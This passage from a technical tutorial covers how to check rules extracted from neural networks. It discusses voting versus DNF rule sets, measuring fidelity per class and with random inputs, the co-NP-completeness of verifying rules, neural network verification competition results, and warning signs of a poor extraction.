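| DNF for approvals (Rules 2 and 3), otherwise refuse | approve |

In a true DNF, one matching term determines the output, but when rules are combined by vote, other rules can outweigh it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use a majority vote for ECLAIRE's rules, with a default class for inputs that match no rule. The 2026 version of *NeuroRule* gives each rule a coefficient, adds up the coefficients for each class and picks the class with the highest total. An auditor who finds Rule 1 in a voting set therefore can't conclude that the set refuses everyone the rule describes.

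Voting also changes which rules are redundant. In a DNF for approvals, Rule 2 covers everything Rule 3 covers, so deleting Rule 3 doesn't change the output. In the majority vote, deleting it produces a tie for the 82-year-old. A program that shortens DNFs can therefore change the output of a voting set, so anyone who uses one has to measure fidelity again.

The default needs a separate check because it alone determines the output for inputs that match none of the three rules, such as a 40-year-old with an income of 3,000. If 60% of test inputs match no rule, the rules explain only the other 40%.

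If each rule predicts the network's class on every input it matches, overlapping rules always agree. Every procedure for choosing between them then gives the same answer, and only the default, which covers inputs that no rule matches, still needs checking.

### Measure fidelity in more than one place

The first measurement should use records that were left out of the extraction. It should report agreement for each class separately, because overall agreement can be high even when the rules match the network poorly on one class.

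In the tumour-type data, for example, one type is far more common than the other. ECLAIRE's rules matched the network on 89.4% of patients, but their AUC was only 77.4%, compared with 88.4% for the network. If Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues calculated AUC from the predicted classes, as seems likely from their figures, it equals the average of the accuracies on the two types. In that case, the network was right for about 85% of patients with the rarer type and the rules for about 63%, so the two disagreed on at least a fifth of these patients, about twice the overall rate.

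Two figures are useful for each class. For the "refuse" class, the first is the share of cases the network refuses that the rules also refuse, which falls when rules are missing. The second is the share of cases the rules refuse that the network also refuses, which falls when rules are too broad.

You can then use random inputs to test combinations that are missing from the records. If the rules and the network disagree on a share p of all inputs, the chance that they agree on all N random inputs is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/N, so if they agree on all N, you can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N. The table applies this to a network with 30 yes-or-no inputs, which have about 1.07 billion combinations.

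| Random inputs, all agreeing | Disagreement is below | Inputs that could still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.2 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 320,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,200 |

Lowering the limit to less than one input would take about 3.2 billion draws, three times the number of rows in the truth table. Running the network on every row would take less computation and would show for certain whether the rules match it.

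Random draws are especially poor at testing long rules. A term with 20 of the 30 conditions covers 1,024 inputs, and 10,000 random draws have less than a 1% chance of hitting any of them. It is better to fix the term's conditions and vary the rest, which here means running all 1,024 inputs. Near misses, which break one condition of a term and match no other rule, are also worth testing. The DNF gives them the default class, so if the network still gives them the term's class, either the condition is unnecessary or a rule is missing.

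Finally, fidelity needs measuring on inputs unlike the training data. *NeuroRule* created such a test by training networks on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of patients and setting aside those with extreme values.

### Prove the rules

Tests can find disagreements but can't rule them out. To prove that a DNF matches a network exactly, with "false" as the default, someone has to show two things:

1. For each term, no input meets the term and gets the output "false".
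2. No input fails every term and gets the output "true".

The three-input neuron needs three such checks. When x1 is true, the sum is at least 2. When x2 and x3 are both true, it is also at least 2. When x1 is false and either x2 or x3 is false, it is at most 1.

For larger networks, Wurm proved in 2025 that checking whether rules hold is co-NP-complete, so a true rule can be much harder to confirm than a false one is to refute. The proof starts from the 3SAT problem, which asks whether any input satisfies an AND of ORs with three conditions in each OR. It turns the formula into a network of ReLUs:

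1. For each variable, one unit represents "true" and another "false". Their values lie between 0 and 1, and at most one of the two is above 0.
2. For each OR, a unit adds up the values of its three conditions and caps the total at 1.
3. If there are q ORs, the output unit adds up their values and subtracts q − 1. Negative results become 0.

The output can reach 1 only if every OR has the value 1. So the rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, and a fast rule checker would also solve 3SAT quickly. Allowing fractional inputs doesn't change this. An input of 0.7 gives its variable's "true" unit the value 0.4, and three such values can bring an OR to 1. But if every OR reaches 1, rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that satisfies the formula.

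The rule in this construction is very simple, so the difficulty comes from the network. Wurm proves the same result for M-of-N rules and for Boolean networks, whose neurons are either on or off and have weights of −1, 0 or 1.

Two other properties depend only on the rules. A rule set is *consistent* if some network could satisfy all its rules, and *exhaustive* if the rules allow at most one output for every input. Both are co-NP-hard to check when if-parts can combine ANDs, ORs and NOTs freely.

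Consistency is much easier to check when each rule has a single term over yes-or-no inputs. The check only requires comparing terms that predict different classes, since two terms overlap unless one contains a condition that the other negates. Rules 1 and 2 of the loan example fail this test, so no network can match both. Exhaustiveness is still hard to check, because the terms together must cover every input. Adding a default makes any set exhaustive, but the default can still be wrong.

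Wurm also proves that a finite set of propositional, M-of-N or slanted-boundary rules can completely determine a ReLU network's output only if the network is constant. Wherever the output slopes, one can shift its values slightly without breaking any rule. This result applies to the network's numerical score, but someone extracting a classifier usually needs only the class. A rule such as "approve if x is at least 0.5, otherwise refuse" gives the class for every input, even though it doesn't determine the score.

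### What current solvers can prove

Solvers have become useful despite the problem's worst-case hardness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. For each problem, the tool had to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

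These results don't mean that solvers can check 94% of extracted rules. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but its properties concern small changes to particular images. A rule usually covers a much larger region. The following benchmarks come closer to that:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Network | What the property covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collisions) | 5 | 300 ReLUs | ranges of aircraft states |
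| Cersyve (control systems) | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | every state within set bounds |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 128 hidden units | a box around rewordings of one sentence |
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 2 to 100 | one hidden layer | every combination of 0s and 1s |

SAT ReLU is close to Wurm's construction. It turns 100 random 3SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks, so the organisers know the right answers in advance. Each network has a second output that is zero when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and positive otherwise, and a counterexample must keep this output at zero. Anyone proving rules over yes-or-no inputs needs a similar restriction. Otherwise the solver may report a counterexample in which the input for "self-employed" is 0.5, a value no applicant can have.

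The default is harder to check than a term. The competition's properties are ORs of ANDs, and with 18 three-condition terms, describing the inputs that fail every term can take 3¹⁸ ANDs, or about 387 million. Writing the rules as a small second network avoids this, because the solver can then search for an input on which the two networks differ. The competition's new file format allows properties that involve several networks.

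Short rule sets also take less time to prove. Each ACAS Xu problem had a limit of 116 seconds. With the same limit for each rule, proving 18 rules and a default would take at most 37 minutes, while proving 4,000 rules could take more than five days.

Solvers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and fourth-placed NeuralSAT 94 times. Running the network is enough to check a counterexample, but a claimed proof is harder to check, so Ladner and colleagues want solvers to output their proofs eventually. Many solvers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so a proved rule could still fail very close to a decision boundary. For an important rule, it is worth checking the answer with a second solver.

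### Agreement is not explanation

The evolved rules in *NeuroRule* were usually more accurate than the network on unfamiliar patients, so the two must disagree on some of them. The table gives the results for networks trained on the middle 80% of patients. The last column is the gap between the two accuracies on unfamiliar patients, which is the minimum share of those patients on which the rules and the network disagree.

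| Data set | Familiar patients: network, rules | Unfamiliar patients: network, rules | Minimum disagreement on unfamiliar patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100%, 94.7% | 75.9%, 90.9% | 15.0% |
| Heart disease | 88.8%, 90.0% | 77.7%, 82.9% | 5.2% |
| Diabetes | 74.9%, 72.0% | 69.2%, 70.0% | 0.8% |

For breast cancer, the network was right about every patient it was trained on, so the rules' fidelity on those patients equals their accuracy, 94.7%. On new patients, their fidelity was at most 85%. Another version of the method also rewarded short rule sets, and cut the average for breast cancer from 38.6 conditions to 1.5. These short sets were right for 92.5% of new patients. The network was wrong for a quarter of those patients, and an inspector would learn almost nothing from the short sets about why it made those errors.

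The rules were sometimes less accurate than the network. When the network was trained on the middle 95% of patients, it correctly classified 98.7% of the unfamiliar breast-cancer patients, while the rules correctly classified 93.3%.

The researchers also evolved rules from random inputs labelled by the network, for cases where the original data are no longer available. For heart disease, this lowered accuracy on familiar patients from 90.0% to 83.5%. The researchers suggest that the rules reproduced the network's behaviour in regions where it had little training data. If so, these rules may describe the network better in those regions but less well on real patients.

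High fidelity doesn't guarantee good predictions, either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a linear model to imitate a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The imitation accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in real costs. The network itself accounted for 87% of the variation in real costs, and a linear model trained directly on them accounted for 78%. The small part of the network's behaviour that the imitation missed was evidently important for predicting costs. A rule set that disagrees with its network on only a few per cent of inputs could have the same problem, although this study tested only linear models.

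Rules can also match a network's outputs while relying on different inputs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that agreement in predictions does not imply agreement about which inputs matter. If age and years since graduation rise together in a bank's records, the network may use age while the rules use only years since graduation. Fidelity on the records would be high, and an inspector checking the rules for age discrimination would see nothing wrong. To test for this, one can compare each input's influence on the network's output with its influence on the rules' output.

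*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) measures how often good predictions come from the wrong formula. Its model learns DNFs from labelled examples, not from a network, so a known DNF can serve as the correct answer. For each setting, Phua generated 2,000 random DNFs over 12 variables and counted how often the model's answer was logically equivalent to the original.

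| True DNF | Recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 term, 1 condition | 99.5% |
| 1 term, 3 conditions | 81.7% |
| 4 terms, 1 condition each | 34.2% |
| 4 terms, 3 conditions each | 24.0% |

Prediction accuracy stayed between 85% and 100% throughout, but a program can score in this range while missing a whole term. If four terms have three conditions each and share no variables, each term is the only one that matches on 1/8 × (7/8)³, or 8.4%, of all rows. A program that misses one term and gets the other three right is still correct on 91.6% of rows.

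One can test an extraction program the same way, by building networks that compute known DNFs, running the program on them and counting how often it returns an equivalent formula. A program that fails on a DNF with four short terms is unlikely to be reliable on a real network.

### Signs of a bad extraction

Some problems show up before anyone runs a solver:

- The number of rules swings between training folds (different divisions of the same data), as REM-D's did on the XOR task. ECLAIRE's average of 87 rules had a standard deviation of only 16. A network can change between folds too, so it helps to repeat the extraction on one fixed network.
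- Rules test inputs that shouldn't matter. On the XOR task, many of the rules from REM-D and DeepRED tested the eight irrelevant inputs, which ECLAIRE's rules rarely did. The network may really use such an input, so the next step is to flip it and see whether the network's output changes.
- Fidelity is high overall and poor for one class, as with the rarer tumour type.
- The rules change when the amount of data does. For diabetes, Phua lists one rule that requires high glucose and older age, and another, learned from fewer examples, that also requires high blood pressure and thick skin folds.
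- Some terms are plainly redundant. One of Phua's DNFs for unacceptable cars has the terms "two seats and low safety", "two seats and safety not high" and "two seats". The last covers the other two, so the true length is one term instead of three.
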